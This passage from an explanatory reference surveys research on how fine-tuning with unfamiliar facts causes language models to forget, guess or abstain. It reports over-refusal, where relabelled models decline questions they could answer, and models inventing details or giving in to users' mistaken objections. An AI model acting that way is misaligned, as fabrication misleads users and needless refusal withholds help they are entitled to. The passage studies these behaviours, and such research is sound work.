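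Kang and colleagues define "unfamiliar" more loosely than SliCK does. For TriviaQA, they drew 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. A question the model got right five times out of 12 therefore counted as unfamiliar, whereas SliCK would classify it as Known. From some of the "I don't know" labels, the model must have learned to withhold answers it could sometimes have given.

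### Rewards and reward models that guess

The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning, except that the best blind guess is the response that earns the highest average reward on unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes that both gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. One gave −3 for abstaining and the other gave 0.

The first scheme is equivalent to a right-or-wrong reward, since adding 3 to every score and dividing by 5 gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess with a chance of being right therefore beats abstaining. Under the second scheme, guessing beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 60%, so abstaining is better than a random choice among four options, which is right 25% of the time.

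The models behaved as expected from these thresholds. On both MMLU and TriviaQA, as questions became less familiar, copies trained with the first reward guessed more often, while those trained with the second abstained more often. Before this stage, Kang and colleagues had trained the models to abstain some of the time, which Schulman thought necessary. They also changed the reward used in training, which Naboulsi says a causal test must do, although they did so only for a small model on narrow tasks.

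These rewards came from an answer key, but for long texts developers usually need a reward model, which may not have learned the facts either. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether an answer was correct. Whether or not an unfamiliar answer was true, the models gave it a high score if all the unfamiliar examples in their training data were correct, and a low score if all of them were false.

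A reward model that overrates unfamiliar claims is especially harmful because it rewards the assistant for inventing details. Kang and colleagues therefore tried to build one that errs towards low scores. They trained it on accuracy-labelled texts from a model with the same base, Llama 2 7B. Because the two models had the same gaps in knowledge, the claims the reward model couldn't judge were usually wrong and had low labels. A standard reward model was trained on texts from GPT-3.5, which has broader knowledge, so some claims that the reward model couldn't judge had high labels.

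They then used each reward model to train an assistant to write biographies and plot summaries of films and books. They based the rewards on +2 for each true claim and −3 for each false one. The table gives the average share of claims that FActScore classified as true.

| | Supervised fine-tuning only | With the standard reward model | With the cautious reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
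| Plot summaries | 45% | 54% | 80% |

The cautiously trained model made at least as many true claims as the one trained only by supervised fine-tuning, and far fewer false ones, so it didn't score higher merely by saying less. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet series, the supervised model invented a yellow dog and its young owner, while the cautiously trained model described it as a series of short films featuring puppets.

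This comparison is harder to interpret than the TriviaQA one. The cautious reward model was trained on texts similar to those it later scored, which may have made it more accurate in general. Some of its advantage might come from that accuracy rather than from giving low scores to unfamiliar claims.

### Forgetting in one study, guessing in the other

In Gekhman and colleagues' main experiments, the model always answers. It gets almost all Unknown questions wrong whatever the fine-tuning data, so these questions can hardly show an increase in fabrication. The differences in accuracy come from questions that the base model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues use this lost accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, which they say covers both facts the model has lost and facts it still holds but fails to give. This reference calls both cases factual forgetting.

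Kang and colleagues study what a model does when it doesn't know the answer, which is closer to fabrication. Their results show that the training signal for unfamiliar questions can make a model guess or abstain, but not that fine-tuning on true answers makes it fabricate more than its base model did. The experiments also don't include a model fine-tuned only on familiar facts, so they don't show whether removing the unfamiliar examples would reduce guessing. Such a model might still answer every question, because its fine-tuning would include no examples of abstaining.

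These experiments therefore give only indirect support to the original worry that true but unfamiliar answers teach a model to invent things. Gekhman and colleagues include a comparison with training on familiar facts alone, but the models in that comparison get no practice at abstaining. Kang and colleagues let the model abstain but don't include that comparison. Both studies found that relabelling unfamiliar questions as "I don't know" sharply reduced false answers, one in PaLM 2-S and the other in Llama 2 7B.

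### Replications on newer models

Gekhman and colleagues used a single model, but later work has repeated their main result on several others. Kaplan and colleagues, whose co-authors include Gekhman, reproduced it on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their main test used only held-out HighlyKnown facts, so almost every wrong answer meant the model had lost a fact it knew before fine-tuning. Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on either familiar or unfamiliar facts and tested them on ordinary EntityQuestions.

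Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, gained more control by inventing 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a field of study. They taught the models about 2,000 of these people through further pretraining. The familiar facts for fine-tuning came from half of those 2,000, the test questions came from the other half, and the unfamiliar facts came from the remaining 1,000 people. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of each model on only familiar facts. For other copies, all the fine-tuning facts of one type, such as birth years, were unfamiliar.

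The table shows accuracy at the end of training. The row for Dang and colleagues averages the results for the four types of fact, each tested on the copy of the model for which that type was unfamiliar.

| Study | Model | Unfamiliar share of training facts | Accuracy with familiar facts only | Accuracy with unfamiliar facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | PaLM 2-S | All | 43% (MaybeKnown) | 26% |
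| Kaplan and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Half | 96% | 78% |
| Kaplan and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B | Half | 95–97% | 85–86% |
| Gong and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | All | 39% | 25% |
| Gong and colleagues | Mistral 7B | All | 34% | 18% |
| Dang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | All of the tested type | 54% | 25% |

The effect appears in every model, but the tests and training data differ too much between rows to give a single size. When half the training facts were unfamiliar, the models lost about 10 to 18 points on facts they had known well, and more on facts they had known less securely. In Kaplan and colleagues' tests, accuracy on MaybeKnown questions fell by 18 to 21 points. WeaklyKnown questions were an exception, because accuracy on them fell from about 16% to 5% after training only on HighlyKnown facts, but only to about 14% after training on the mixed data. This supports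 Gekhman's finding that the best-known facts aren't always the best training data.

Larger models aren't clearly safer. Kaplan's 7- and 8-billion-parameter models lost less than the 1.5-billion one, but Dang and colleagues found the opposite. Qwen 2.5 1.5B lost about half its correct answers on the affected type, while Qwen 2.5 32B lost 74% and Qwen3 8B lost 81%, even though the two larger models trained for only one epoch. None of these experiments tested a leading commercial model.

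Dang and colleagues also found that the damage depends on how the unfamiliar facts are distributed. As the share of unfamiliar birth years rose, accuracy on birth years fell slowly at first, provided some familiar ones remained in the data. Without any familiar ones, even a small number of unfamiliar birth years sharply reduced accuracy. Other types of fact lost only about 1 to 3% of correct answers in most runs. On real EntityQuestions facts, the loss for the affected type was 37%, which is smaller than with invented people but still large.

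These results make early stopping look less reliable than it did in 2024. In Dang's experiments, Qwen 2.5 1.5B had already lost 52% of its correct answers on the affected type after one epoch. Gong and colleagues found a 12-point gap between their two copies of Llama 3.1 8B at early stopping, and it grew only to about 14 points with full training. Dang's facts about invented people, learned in a brief extra round of pretraining, may have been easier to disrupt than PaLM's HighlyKnown facts, but that can't explain Gong's result, which involved real facts. Another study using synthetic data, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged knowledge of earlier ones, while the new facts took longer to learn. Mixing old facts back into the data only partly helped.

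Most of these experiments use concentrated sets of short factual questions, unlike ordinary assistant training. The effect seems to be smaller with more realistic text. When Gong and colleagues trained models to write biographies, the copies trained on familiar people scored only two to three points higher on FActScore. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca dataset. Accuracy on 229 familiar facts first rose from 82% to 87%, then fell to 79.5% by the fifth epoch, about six questions below the starting point. The experiment had no training run limited to familiar facts, so it can't show that unfamiliar facts caused the decline.

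Kang's findings have had less direct follow-up. The closest later evidence comes from *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tuned a finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Before training, the assistant declined to answer 3,189 of about 21,000 questions, or 15%. After training on one unfamiliar fact it declined 758, and after ten it declined none. The model trained on ten facts also repeated itself, giving its most frequent answer, the French town of Alençon, 9,393 times.

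Unfamiliar facts may not be the cause of this loss of abstention. Pletenev and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on familiar facts alone, and adding ten familiar facts to the single unfamiliar one reduced the refusals from 758 to zero. Training on short, direct answers may be enough to stop a model from abstaining, whether or not it already knew those answers.

Some of the lost accuracy is also recoverable. Gong and colleagues put solved examples in the prompt, some with the reasoning written out. At early stopping, this raised accuracy on EntityQuestions from 28% to 42% for the Llama copy trained on unfamiliar facts, and from 40% to 43% for the copy trained on familiar facts. The gap shrank from 12 points to two. They chose the prompts that worked best for the copy trained on unfamiliar facts, which exaggerates the recovery. But a prompt can't restore thousands of facts that are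 no longer in the model, so much of the knowledge that seemed lost must still have been there.

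## Whether the model learns to guess or loses what it knew

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts makes a model worse at questions it used to answer, which has three competing explanations. The first is that the model learns a habit of answering, as Schulman and Goldberg described. The second is that storage is limited, so new facts push out old ones. The third is interference. If a model stores similar subjects in similar ways, changing what it has learned about one may also change its answers about others.

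Kaplan and colleagues designed experiments to separate these explanations. They reasoned that a learned habit should do the same damage whatever the new facts are about. Limited storage should cause widespread losses that grow with the number of new facts, and interference should mainly damage facts about similar subjects. More than one of these effects could be happening at once.

### Invented places and random identifiers

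In their main test, they trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar facts. The model learned the question format in the first epoch or two, and its accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model memorized the unfamiliar facts, and levelled off once it had learned them.

To find out why, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model invented facts that all stated which country a place is in. They made some place names by combining parts of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and used random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee, for others. They assigned each place a real country and trained separate copies of the model on between a thousand and a million of these facts. Every copy learned all of its new facts and still got at least 90% of the familiar training facts right.

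With a million name-like places, accuracy on the held-out known facts fell 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it fell 0 to 4 points, however many facts the model learned. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels made little difference. Accuracy still fell about 40 points with a million name-like places and 4 points with a million random identifiers.

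They also made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place with pieces of random identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the model's internal representation of each kind resembled its representations of real cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction and 0 for two that are unrelated.

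| Kind of place name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost after learning 10,000 facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

The more the new names resembled real ones, the more the model forgot. This is strong evidence for interference, because the number of facts, the question and the training method were the same in all four rows.

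It also shows that limited storage didn't cause the forgetting in these experiments. It is weaker evidence about whether limited storage ever does, because each invented fact is a choice among roughly 200 countries. A million of them contain only about eight million bits, which is little for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The case against a learned habit is weaker. Training on random identifiers gave the model just as much practice at naming countries it had no basis for, and it kept its knowledge of real places. So this practice doesn't by itself damage known facts. But a habit could depend on similarity too, since a model might learn to guess when it sees a string like Loc_fcfb46ee and still treat real names as before. More importantly, Schulman's argument was about questions the model can't answer, which this experiment didn't test.

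### How learning about Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the interference with a simple model of memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has a key, k, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Each possible answer, such as Italy, has a list of its own, u. The memory, W, is a table of numbers that adds up one contribution for each stored fact:

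W = Σ u(answer) k(subject)ᵀ

To answer a question about Milan, the network computes a score for every country y,

score of y = u(y)ᵀ W k(Milan)

and gives the country with the highest score. When training adds the fact that Bergadena is in Greece, it changes the score of Greece for Milan by

η × ⟨u(Greece), u(Greece) − ū⟩ × ⟨k(Bergadena), k(Milan)⟩

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, and ū is the average of the answer lists, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The middle factor concerns only the answer and shrinks as the model learns the new fact. The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. For a random identifier assigned to Greece, the middle factor is just as large, but the overlap with Milan is smaller, so the training step affects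 Milan less.

Suppose, for example, that a model asked which country Milan is in scores Italy 2 points higher than Greece, and that each new fact about a place in Greece raises Greece's score for that place by 1 point. If the new places have an overlap of 0.7 with Milan, each fact also raises Greece's score for Milan by 0.7 points, so three facts are enough to make the model answer Greece. With an overlap of 0.1, it would take more than 20.

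In practice the new places are in many countries, so their effects partly cancel out. What remains grows with the square root of the number of new facts and in proportion to their typical overlap. The chance of forgetting a fact then depends on

m / (η √(S/d))

where m is the lead of the right answer over its nearest rival, S is the number of new facts times their average squared overlap with the old one, and d is the length of the keys. The smaller this ratio, the likelier the model is to forget. A hundred times as many new facts would therefore make the typical disturbance ten times larger. Facts with a small lead should be the first to go, which fits the larger losses on facts the model knew less securely.

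The theory predicts which names will cause more forgetting, but not how much more. Based on the similarities in the table, name-like places should disturb the memory only about 1.6 times as strongly as random identifiers, yet at a million facts they caused roughly ten times as much forgetting. The theory also oversimplifies a real transformer by treating it as one simple memory.

### Two ways to protect known facts

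Kaplan and colleagues suggest updating only part of the network when a developer wants to teach a model a format or style without new facts. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately and seem to hold much of the factual knowledge. When they updated only the attention layers, the model learned the question format but almost none of the unfamiliar facts, and it forgot very little.

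The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn the new facts. The researchers first trained the model for one epoch on familiar facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained it on the full mixture with an added penalty whenever its output probabilities moved away from those of the frozen copy. The loss is

loss = next-token loss + λ × divergence from the frozen copy

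where λ sets the strength of the penalty. They used λ = 1. A weaker penalty allowed more forgetting, and a stronger one slowed the learning of new facts.

The table gives the results for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. LoRA did best among the alternatives that limit changes in the parameters rather than in the output.

| Training method | Unfamiliar facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
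| Familiar facts only | None in the data | 96% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94% | 78% |
| Attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| LoRA | 95% | 83% |
| Self-distillation | 93% | 91% |

Self-distillation cut the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. It also worked on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which kept about 95% of their known facts, roughly ten points more than with standard fine-tuning.

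The penalty needs to cover only the most likely next tokens. In a test with 10,000 name-like places, applying it to just the 76 tokens that the frozen copy ranked highest worked about as well as applying it to the whole vocabulary. Applying it to 76 random tokens did not prevent forgetting. This makes sense if forgetting happens when a wrong answer, such as Greece, becomes more likely than the right one.

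The model's internal representations changed in a similar pattern. While the model learned the format, its representations of held-out places shifted by about 5%, whatever the new names looked like. The shift then grew to about 11% under standard fine-tuning on places with name-like labels, but stayed near 5% with random identifiers and with self-distillation on name-like labels.

The evidence for the attention-only remedy is less consistent. The researchers tried updating different parts of the network, and the updates that taught the model more new facts also made it forget more, so the benefit seems to come from not learning the facts rather than from anything special about attention. An appendix also says that training all the attention parameters is not enough and that only one group of them should change, which contradicts the 93% in the table.

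Real instruction data is messier, so Kaplan and colleagues also tried both remedies on the 15,000 Alpaca examples. They used a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, to compare the resulting assistants' answers to 200 instructions with reference answers.

| | Accuracy on 229 familiar facts | Answers preferred to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
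| Self-distillation | 85% | 52% |
| Attention layers only | 86% | 47% |

Both remedies left the model with more usable knowledge than standard fine-tuning did, but self-distillation's advantage was only 13 questions. Its lead in preference scores may be due to chance, since those scores varied by a point or two between runs of the same model. A developer who stopped standard fine-tuning at its peak, after the third epoch, would have kept as many facts without either remedy, though the judge preferred the answers from an epoch later.

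### Lost facts or lost access

Training a network on a new fact could damage an old one by changing either what is stored or how the network retrieves it. Two studies that used facts about invented people differ on which matters more.

*How do language models learn facts?* gives evidence that fine-tuning damages stored knowledge. The researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on invented biographies, then fine-tuned it on new people. Within a few hundred steps, the model lost much of its knowledge of the original people, and it lost more when there were more new people. Fine-tuning on a subset of the original people did not cause this loss. The model's attention patterns barely changed during fine-tuning, and a toy network without attention layers showed the same behaviour, so the researchers attributed the loss to changes in the feed-forward layers.

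Dang and colleagues measured how much attention Qwen 2.5 1.5B gave to a person's name as it began its answer. They found that the more unfamiliar facts of a given type the training data contained, the less attention the name got and the more known facts of that type the model got wrong. Adding a penalty for changes to the attention layers' output greatly reduced this loss of accuracy, which suggests that the shift in attention helped to cause it. But when all the training facts were familiar, attention to names normally rose, and the penalty lowered accuracy by about 4% by preventing this rise.

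They then tried to repair the damage with a method they call KnownPatch, which trains a model on unfamiliar facts first and on a small number of familiar ones at the end. When familiar facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy came close to that of a model trained only on familiar facts. Accuracy was lower when the same data was in random order. Even a 5% patch helped, and it also improved accuracy on types of fact that were missing from the patch. The test questions concerned people who weren't in the fine-tuning data, so the patch can't have worked by teaching the model the answers again. Much of the knowledge must still have been in the network, as it was in Gong's experiments with worked examples in the prompt.

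These findings are easier to reconcile with Kaplan's than with each other. Attention depends on the feed-forward layers' output, so changing those layers could reduce attention to names even if the attention parameters stay fixed. This could explain why training only the feed-forward layers caused as much forgetting as training everything. It doesn't explain why attention stayed stable in the smaller model trained from scratch, but that model was trained only on biographies and may be a poor guide to how larger models behave. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that interference may damage recall without erasing the facts.

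The drop in attention also makes it more plausible that a learned habit of guessing is part of the cause of forgetting. While a model is still learning that an unfamiliar person attended a certain university, the name doesn't help it predict the answer. It can reduce its error by relying on the rest of the question and naming a common university, much like the blind guess Kang and colleagues described. If it then relies less on names in general, it will also give wrong answers about people it already knew about. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

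Wording affects how far the damage spreads. Dang and colleagues trained the model on unfamiliar facts in a reasoning task, such as working out which field a person's degree belongs to, and tested it on rewritten versions of the task. Accuracy fell by 17 to 19% on versions with similar wording, whether or not the meaning was the same, but by only 6 to 7% on versions with different wording. The damage also spread mainly to inputs that looked like the training data in Kaplan's experiments, which varied the names rather than the rest of the question.

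### Questions the model never could answer

None of this settles whether fine-tuning teaches models to fabricate. Kaplan and colleagues count only forgotten facts, not how often the model invents an answer about a place it never knew. Studies of how models handle unfamiliar names address this question more directly.

Base models guess when they don't know a fact. In *How do language models learn facts?*, a small transformer at first predicted birthplaces and employers according to how common they were, the best it could do without knowing the individuals. As soon as it learned facts about particular people, and before any fine-tuning, it also began to make overconfident wrong predictions about people it had never seen. It was still less confident about them than about people in its training data, so there was some internal difference that later training could use.

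*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found such a difference in Google's Gemma 2 models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many patterns, only a few of which are active at a time. One pattern was active for names the base model could recall facts about, such as LeBron James or the song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for names it couldn't recall facts about, such as Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player, or "Turquoise Submarine". The same two patterns distinguished known from unknown names for players, films, cities and songs.

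The researchers then changed these patterns in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the unknown-name pattern made the model decline to answer almost every time. Removing that pattern from the network made it decline much less often. Strengthening the known-name pattern only slightly changed how often it declined, but made it invent details about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

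The patterns came from the base model, and Google had included examples of declining in Gemma's fine-tuning data. So fine-tuning seems to have connected an existing signal to a new response. This further supports Schulman's assumption that models have an internal sign of what they know. But the signal is far from perfect. In an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, the best uncertainty pattern ranked a random wrong answer as more doubtful than a random right one about 73% of the time.

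The unknown-name pattern also reduced attention to the name in the parts of the network that retrieve facts. Attention to names also fell in Dang's models after training on unfamiliar facts. Perhaps such training makes a model process familiar names more like unfamiliar ones, but neither group tested this.

In a 2025 article in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers described a more detailed version of the mechanism, which they found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first gave the model, without the usual chat format, an unfinished sentence about which sport Michael Batkin, an unknown name, plays. The model completed it with "pickleball". When they asked the same thing as a user's question, it replied that it could find no record of him.

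The researchers traced which internal patterns led to this reply. A group of "can't answer" patterns was active by default whenever the prompt was formatted as a conversation with an assistant. When the question was about Michael Jordan, patterns for known names suppressed the "can't answer" patterns, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-name patterns for Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

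At least in this model, fine-tuning made declining to answer the default. This is the opposite of what the imitation argument would lead us to expect, and it means assistant training can remove fabrications as well as add them. It doesn't refute the argument, which is about fine-tuning data that contains answers the model doesn't know and no examples of declining, because Anthropic had trained this model specifically to avoid making things up.

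The same mechanism can also fail without any forgetting. Asked to name a paper by the well-known AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, it declined to answer. The known-name patterns were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline that question too. It seems to have recognized his name and treated this as a sign that it knew the answer.

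These are case studies of a few prompts in one model. The researchers had to change the patterns by large amounts to get clear effects, and activating the unknown-name patterns in a prompt about Michael Jordan wasn't enough to make the model decline to answer. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

Later fine-tuning can make an assistant less likely to decline unanswerable questions without removing the internal signal that distinguishes them. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the assistant Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. The model became much less likely to say that a question had no answer, but a simple classifier could still tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones from the model's internal activity. A classifier built on the model before fine-tuning also worked afterwards,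 so the signal had hardly changed.

Sixty training steps on examples of honest behaviour restored much of what the assistant had lost. Shi and colleagues also tried resetting a selected group of neurons, the network's individual units, to their values before fine-tuning, with small corrections so that they still worked with the rest. When unanswerable questions were about made-up concepts, the model refused them 14 percentage points more often than answerable ones before this repair and 36 points more often after it. When the questions had false premises, however, the difference shrank from 23 to 18 points. Accuracy on HotpotQA barely changed (30.7% before, 30.3% after).

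This looks like a learned habit of answering, since the model stopped acting on a distinction it could still make. But the quick recovery might partly reflect new learning, and the classifier may have detected the wording of unanswerable questions. The researchers also didn't compare training on familiar facts with training on unfamiliar ones, so practice at answering may have been enough by itself, as it may have been in Pletenev's experiment.

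The readiness to answer may also come partly from pretraining. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for neurons whose activity predicted wrong answers in six fine-tuned models. Using fewer than one in a thousand neurons, they correctly classified 70 to 84% of trivia answers as right or wrong, compared with 56 to 68% using the same number of random neurons. The method was less reliable on questions about things that don't exist, where accuracy ranged from 43% to 97%.

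Strengthening these neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's mistaken objections and follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply, which includes making up answers. The neurons also predicted errors in the corresponding base models, so fine-tuning didn't create them, though it could have strengthened their effect.

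Persona vectors, a related method from Anthropic, could help measure such changes. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers start from a description of a trait, such as a tendency to hallucinate, and find the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to it. They can then check whether fine-tuning moves the model in that direction, and flag the training examples most likely to move it. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning so that the model can fit the data without shifting in that direction itself. A shift towards hallucination would suggest that the model's tendency had changed, rather than that it had lost particular facts, but it wouldn't by itself show that unfamiliar facts were the cause.

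A more direct test, which none of these studies ran, would start with an assistant that already declines questions about people like Michael Batkin. Researchers would fine-tune one copy on familiar facts and another on unfamiliar ones, then count how often each still declined. If the copy trained on unfamiliar facts declined less often, self-distillation might not help as much as it does with forgetting. In Kaplan's version, the frozen copy had already trained for an epoch on questions that always had answers, so the penalty could preserve a tendency to answer along with the facts.

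## Trials of training data matched to the model's knowledge

If unfamiliar facts in the fine-tuning data cause forgetting or fabrication, removing them should reduce both. Removing them helped in Gekhman and colleagues' experiments with short questions, at least after long training, but ordinary instruction data is harder to clean. An answer about a town might make twenty claims, of which the model knows sixteen. Deleting the whole answer would also remove those sixteen claims and an example of how to organize a reply and how much detail to give.

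Researchers have tried several ways to match training data to the model's knowledge. Some methods drop or relabel whole examples, while others cut individual claims or reduce their weight in training. Most depend on an estimate of what the base model knows.

### Dropping unfamiliar examples

Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less*, introduced NOVA, a filter that favours training examples the base model already seems to know. The model writes ten answers to each instruction, and NOVA computes roughly

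familiarity = (share of the ten answers that agree with the training answer) / (spread of the ten answers)

A second model judges which answers mean the same thing. The spread is how much the base model's internal activity differs between answers. A reward model also rates the quality of each example, and NOVA keeps the examples with the best average rank on familiarity and quality.

The table shows results for Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on general instructions with GPT-4's answers. The FActScore results are for biographies, and MT-Bench tests how well a model follows instructions.

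| Training examples | FActScore | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.9 | 64.3 |
| Top 5% by quality | 43.7 | 65.2 |
| Top 5% by familiarity | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Top 5% by both (NOVA) | 50.5 | 64.6 |

NOVA raised FActScore by almost nine points without shortening the biographies, which contained 33.8 claims on average, compared with 32.0 after training on all the data. It also raised Llama 3 70B's score from 53.7 to 60.9. Some of the gain may come from training on fewer and better examples, since three filters that ignore familiarity scored about 47 with the same amount of data. But selecting by familiarity alone gave the highest FActScore, as we would expect if unfamiliar facts do harm. It also gave by far the worst MT-Bench result, so a developer can't simply train on whatever the base model finds most familiar.

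### Relabelling them as "I don't know"

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, kept the unfamiliar questions but changed the target responses. They asked the base model each training question once and treated the question as unfamiliar if the model answered wrongly. In their main version, they trained the model to respond to these questions with the true answer followed by "I am unsure". Later work, such as *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), uses the name R-Tuning for a simpler version that replaces the answer with a phrase like "I don't know".

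Zhang and colleagues also tried the simpler version. They report how many questions each model answered and how accurate those answers were. Multiplying the two gives the shares below for LLaMA 13B on short factual questions from a set called ParaRel.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | After relabelling |
|---|---|---|
| Question types in the training data | 67% right, 33% wrong | 38% right, 6% wrong, 56% declined |
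| New question types | 42% right, 58% wrong | 23% right, 7% wrong, 70% declined |

On question types from the training data, relabelling prevented as many right answers as wrong ones, about 28 of each in every 100 questions. It did better on new types, where it prevented 51 wrong answers and 19 right ones.

The base model got 42% of the first group right, and ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 67%. Many of the questions the base model got wrong were therefore probably ones it could have learned to answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) identifies two causes of over-refusal. One is that the model's knowledge changes in this way during training while the "I don't know" labels stay the same. The other is that similar questions can get opposite labels, which leads the model to decline questions it could answer.

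The relabelled models also declined at least 97% of questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. However, these tests contained no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. Ordinary fine-tuning had mixed effects on the same tests. LLaMA 13B declined 24% of questions with false premises before ordinary fine-tuning and 6% after it, while LLaMA 7B's rate rose from 9% to 18%.

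### Cutting or softening single claims

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Helpfulness-Truthfulness Trade-Off with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, edited answers claim by claim, using the model's own probabilities. For each word of a claim, they looked at the alternatives the model considered likely and computed

confidence = P(same meaning) / (P(same meaning) + P(contradiction))

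Suppose a training answer gives 1928 as the year a bridge opened, and the model assigns a probability of 20% to 1928 and 40% in total to other years. Its confidence in 1928 is 0.2/0.6, or 33%. The calculation ignores alternatives that neither repeat nor contradict the claim, so uncertainty about wording doesn't count as uncertainty about the fact. The score for the whole claim is the product of the confidences for all its words. The researchers removed the quarter of claims with the lowest scores and had GPT-4o join the rest into a new answer.

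Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a set of human-written answers full of niche details. As they increased the share of the set used from 10% to 100%, the share of true claims in the model's biographies fell from 57% to 50%. After they removed the claims the model was uncertain about, more data made it more truthful, so the amount of data can't explain the decline. The models trained for only three epochs, which is further evidence that stopping early doesn't always prevent the harm.

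Removing the claims also made the answers less helpful, according to a judge model. The judge was told to consider depth and detail but ignore correctness, so it would have counted the loss of a false detail against the answer, even though a real user might not mind that loss.

The full method, UNIT, leaves the answer intact and teaches the model to list its doubtful claims at the end. These lists were barely better than chance at identifying false claims. Their average accuracy on true and false claims was 50 to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Even with the best possible cut-off, the confidence score reached only about 62%, so it is a weak guide to truth, although it may still help find unfamiliar facts in training data.

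*PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) also kept the answers intact but changed the training objective. It marks the factual statements in each training answer and rates how poorly supported they are. A sentence that relies on a doubtful one gets the same rating. On doubtful words, training adds a penalty proportional to −ln(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the word in the training answer. The logarithmic term is about 0.7 when p is 50% and 4.6 when p is 99%, so the penalty mostly discourages near-certainty. It applies only where the word is already the model's most probable word and would remain so at a lower probability.

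The average score on three factual tests rose by 0.5 points for Qwen 3 4B, 2.8 for Qwen 3 8B and 1.4 for Llama 3.1 8B. The smallest gain may be noise, since a much weaker penalty left Qwen 3 4B slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. These results also provide little evidence about unfamiliar facts, because the ratings measure how well supported a statement is rather than whether the model knows it. All three tests also give the model text to work from, so they mainly measure whether it misreports that text. The same limit applies to Xu and colleagues' finding that NOVA made Llama 3.1 8B four points worse on these tests.

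### Rewriting answers to what the model can recall

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared several of these approaches with the same base model, prompts and training settings. They also introduced Recall Rewrite, which questions the base model about each claim in a training answer:

1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no factual knowledge, such as opinions.
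2. It writes five different questions about each remaining claim.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each reply supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. The claim counts as known if at least two questions got a supporting reply and no more than two got a contradicting one.
6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims. If too little is left, it substitutes a refusal: "I cannot answer as I have insufficient information."

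For example, one training answer stated that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten times, the base model gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite therefore deleted the claim, even though it was true.

The training data consisted of the opening exchanges from 3,468 crowdsourced English conversations. Qwen 3 4B consistently recalled 79% of the claims that needed knowledge. Rewriting reduced the average answer from 18.5 claims to 16.5 and turned 302 answers into refusals.

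The researchers then asked each fine-tuned model for biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages. The numbers of false claims below are estimates calculated from the number of supported claims and their share of all claims.

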